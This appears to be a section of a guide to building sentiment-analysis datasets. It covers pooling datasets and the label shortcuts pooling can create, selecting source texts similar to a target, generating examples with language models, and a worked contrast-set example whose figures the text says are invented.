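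For sentiment analysis, *Sentiment Analysis* (2026), a master's thesis from Vilnius University, trained classifiers on four of five datasets combined (IMDb, Rotten Tomatoes, Amazon, Spotify app reviews and tweets) and tested them on the fifth. The older types of classifier mostly scored between the best and worst results from training on a single dataset. This fits the question-answering results, where combining datasets protected against a bad choice of source but seldom beat a good one.

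A pool can also create a shortcut that none of its datasets had, as combining the tweets to footballers and politicians would. Suppose a creator combines 10,000 film reviews, of which 80% are positive, with 10,000 tweets, of which 80% are negative. The pool is balanced overall, but a model could label 80% of it correctly just by telling reviews from tweets, and would score about as well on a random test split. The shortcut disappears if positive and negative texts are equally common within each dataset. A creator can check for it by predicting each text's label from the name of its dataset alone, which should do no better than chance.

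### Selecting the source examples closest to a target

If the creator knows where people will use a model, pooling all the datasets may be wasteful. The creator can instead take unlabelled target texts and a large collection of labelled source texts, and train only on the source texts that most resemble the target. Ruder and colleagues compared three ways of selecting them: taking all the training examples from the most similar dataset, choosing the most similar texts one at a time, and choosing small groups of texts.

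The program selects texts in groups because a single review contains too few words for a reliable comparison of word frequencies. In each round, it draws 20,000 random groups of 20 texts from all the sources. It keeps the group whose word frequencies are closest to the target's and removes those texts from the collection. After 80 rounds, it has 1,600 training examples. A random group is also more varied than the 20 nearest texts would be.

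They tested the methods on 25 kinds of product reviews, using each kind as the target in turn. The table gives average accuracy in per cent.

| How the 1,600 training reviews were chosen | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| At random from all other products | 80.2 |
| From the product that five people judged most similar | 76.1 |
| Nearest single reviews, by word frequencies | 77.3 |
| Nearest product, by word frequencies | 81.0 |
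| Nearest groups, by word frequencies | 81.1 |
| Nearest groups, by an autoencoder's representations | 81.7 |

The best method, which used an autoencoder (a network that learns to compress texts and reconstruct them), gained only 1.5 points over random choice. Picking the nearest single reviews by word frequencies was almost 3 points worse than random choice.

Selection helped more when much of the collection was unsuitable. In the earlier test, which consisted mostly of tweets, taking examples from the dataset with the most similar word frequencies raised average accuracy from 53.6% to 58.6%. About two thirds of that gain came from the two review targets. Accuracy rose from 48.1% to 69.5% on laptops and from 56.3% to 71.8% on restaurants. Selection helped less in the product data, where nearly any review contains some useful words of praise or complaint.

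The human judges did worst on music, where their choice of training data gave 50.1% accuracy, compared with 73.4% for random reviews. Ruder and colleagues suggest that music seems close to musical instruments but that reviewers use entirely different words to praise or criticise the two. A simpler explanation may be that the collection has only 332 labelled reviews of musical instruments, 284 of them positive. A classifier trained on those could label almost every review positive and be right about half the time on the music reviews, which are balanced. So a creator should check the size and label balance of a source as well as its similarity.

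To make a dataset more varied, its creator should look for texts unlike those already in it, whereas selecting similar texts prepares a model for one target. Mishra and colleagues (2022) suggest that annotators label only the texts least similar to the existing data, and that creators write more such texts if they are scarce. But the least similar texts will include spam, other languages and formatting errors, so someone has to read them before adding them.

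### Writing or generating new examples

Sometimes no existing dataset contains the combination of length, topic and style that a creator needs, such as short restaurant reviews in a critic's style. The creator can then describe that combination in a profile and ask people or a language model to write matching examples for each label. Annotators who have not seen the intended labels then check the examples.

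Older automatic methods mostly made variants of existing texts. Ng, Cho and Ghassemi (2020), in *SSMBA*, hid or replaced some words in each training text and had a pretrained model fill in the gaps, to make five variants of each. They trained small neural networks from scratch on either SST-2 or IMDb and tested them on the other. The variants raised average accuracy from 71.9% to 73.2% for a recurrent network and from 72.1% to 74.7% for a convolutional one. Randomly inserting, deleting and swapping words was less reliable, and lowered average out-of-distribution accuracy over four sets of reviews by 2 to 3 points.

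Variants of this kind have the same limitation as contrast sets, because filling gaps in an 11-token sentence gives another sentence of about 11 tokens.

Lee, Pujara and colleagues (2023), in *Making Large Language Models Better Data Creators*, had GPT-3.5 write new question-answering datasets from a single example. They gave the model the example and told it to write five more in the same format but with different content. A program discarded duplicates and badly formatted output, then used some of the new examples to start the next round. This continued until the generated dataset was as large as the human-made one it was meant to replace. Each dataset cost about five dollars or less to generate.

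They then trained RoBERTa-large on the generated or the human data. They tried four ways of choosing the next starting example and reported the best result in each test, which favours the generated data. On the human dataset's own test set, models trained on generated data did worse in seven of ten comparisons, in one case by about 20 points. On test sets from other datasets, they did better in nine of ten. They still did better in eight of those ten when the generated data came from one fixed method, which used every new example as a starting point for later ones.

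This is encouraging, but some of the comparisons are uninformative. PIQA and WinoGrande, for example, both offer two possible answers, so guessing would score about 50%. Models trained on either human dataset scored 52% or less on the other, which suggests almost nothing transferred. The clearest gain was between two biomedical datasets, where accuracy rose from 67.1% to 81.4%. The experiment used no sentiment data and did not ask GPT-3.5 to imitate another dataset, so it tests only part of what a creator would do.

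Examples generated over repeated rounds can drift away from the original. When Lee and colleagues chose the next starting example at random, or chose the one least like the last, adding the data generated later sometimes lowered accuracy on a set of riddles. Starting each request from a real text avoids this drift but makes the model more likely to copy that text.

Generated texts may also resemble one another more than human texts do. Zhao and colleagues' classifier, described earlier, could separate GPT-4's paraphrases from a blogger's own posts almost perfectly. If a creator used a model to write only the missing negative reviews, a classifier could learn to associate the model's style with negative opinions. Each writer, human or model, should therefore produce equal numbers of positive and negative texts. Using several models may help, but probably not enough to replace human writers,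 since different models write in many of the same ways.

In 2020, Gardner and colleagues advised against creating contrast sets automatically because a program that could reliably change the label would usually need to be able to do the task already. Current language models do sentiment analysis well enough that this objection mostly no longer applies to it. They can draft both the starting text and the edit, which leaves the creator more time to check labels.

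### A worked example

Suppose a creator has 6,000 training sentences from critics' film reviews, labelled positive or negative, and wants a classifier that also works on other opinions. They take samples from IMDb, SemEval and Yelp, leave out neutral texts, and profile each sample without looking at individual labels. The figures in this example are invented.

| | Own sentences | IMDb | SemEval | Yelp |
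|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words per text | 18 | 230 | 19 | 130 |
| Sentences per text | 1 | 12 | 2 | 9 |
| Topic | Films | Films | 4% films, 96% other | Restaurants and other businesses |
| Style | Critics | Public reviewers | Tweets | Public reviewers |
| Vocabulary covered by own sentences | 60% | 44% | 31% | 35% |

The coverage figures use 50,000 words from each dataset. Coverage between two random samples of the creator's own sentences is 60%, so IMDb's 44% is 16 points below what sampling alone would produce.

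The creator now reserves Yelp for the final test and stops looking at it. They then list the possible combinations of length, topic and style. They don't list vocabulary separately because it largely follows from topic and style.

| Style | Short, film | Short, other topic | Long, film | Long, other topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critic | Own sentences | Empty | Empty | Empty |
| Public reviewer | Empty | Empty | IMDb | Yelp (reserved) |
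| Tweet | SemEval | SemEval | – | – |

Excluding long tweets, which are unrealistic, leaves ten combinations. The creator's sentences cover one, IMDb and SemEval can supply texts for three more, Yelp covers one, and the other five have no texts. The creator deliberately adds nothing to the Yelp combination and keeps restaurants out of all the new texts. The final test will show whether a model can handle long reviews on a new topic after seeing long texts and other topics only in other combinations.

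The creator collects 100 starting texts, 50 positive and 50 negative, for each of the eight combinations to be filled. Of these 800 texts, 300 are real reviews and tweets. Three people and two language models write the other 500, each producing ten positive and ten negative texts for every empty combination. The creator then makes a small edit to each text to reverse its label. Gardner and colleagues needed one to three minutes per edit for most of their datasets, so the 800 edits would take about 13 to 40 hours.

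The result is 800 pairs, with equal numbers of positive and negative texts in each combination, so length, topic and style can't predict the label. The starting texts include both labels because, if they were all positive, every edited text would be negative and any trace of editing would reveal the label.

Three annotators label all 1,600 texts in random order, without seeing the intended labels. In 96 pairs, most annotators disagree with the intended label of at least one version. The creator discards both versions, because keeping only one would upset the balance. This leaves 704 pairs. The creator also searches for sentences shared with Yelp and finds none.

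Next, the creator sets aside a test set of all the texts by one of the people and one of the language models, along with a similar share of the real texts, and keeps both versions in each pair in the same set. That gives 420 pairs for training and 284 for testing. The creator then trains one classifier on the original 6,000 sentences and another on 5,160 of those sentences plus the 840 new texts, so that both have the same number of examples.

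| Test | Original sentences only | With new texts |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 critics' sentences | 92.0% | 91.5% |
| 568 new texts | 79.0% | 86.0% |
| 10,000 Yelp reviews | 84.0% | 86.1% |

The half-point loss on critics' sentences is well within the margin of error. The gain on the new texts is larger than the margin of error, but it could partly reflect the habits of the creator, who edited both the training and the test pairs. Yelp is a better check because the creator wrote none of its reviews, and with 10,000 reviews the margin of error for the difference is about 1 point. If accuracy had risen on the new texts but not on Yelp, the classifier would probably have learned more about the creator's writing style than about sentiment.

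With only about 71 test texts per combination, the margin of error for a single combination is about 8 points. The creator can compare all the long texts with all the short ones, but a low score on one combination is weak evidence of a problem. If they revise the dataset because of the Yelp result, Yelp becomes development data, and the next version will need a different dataset for its final test.
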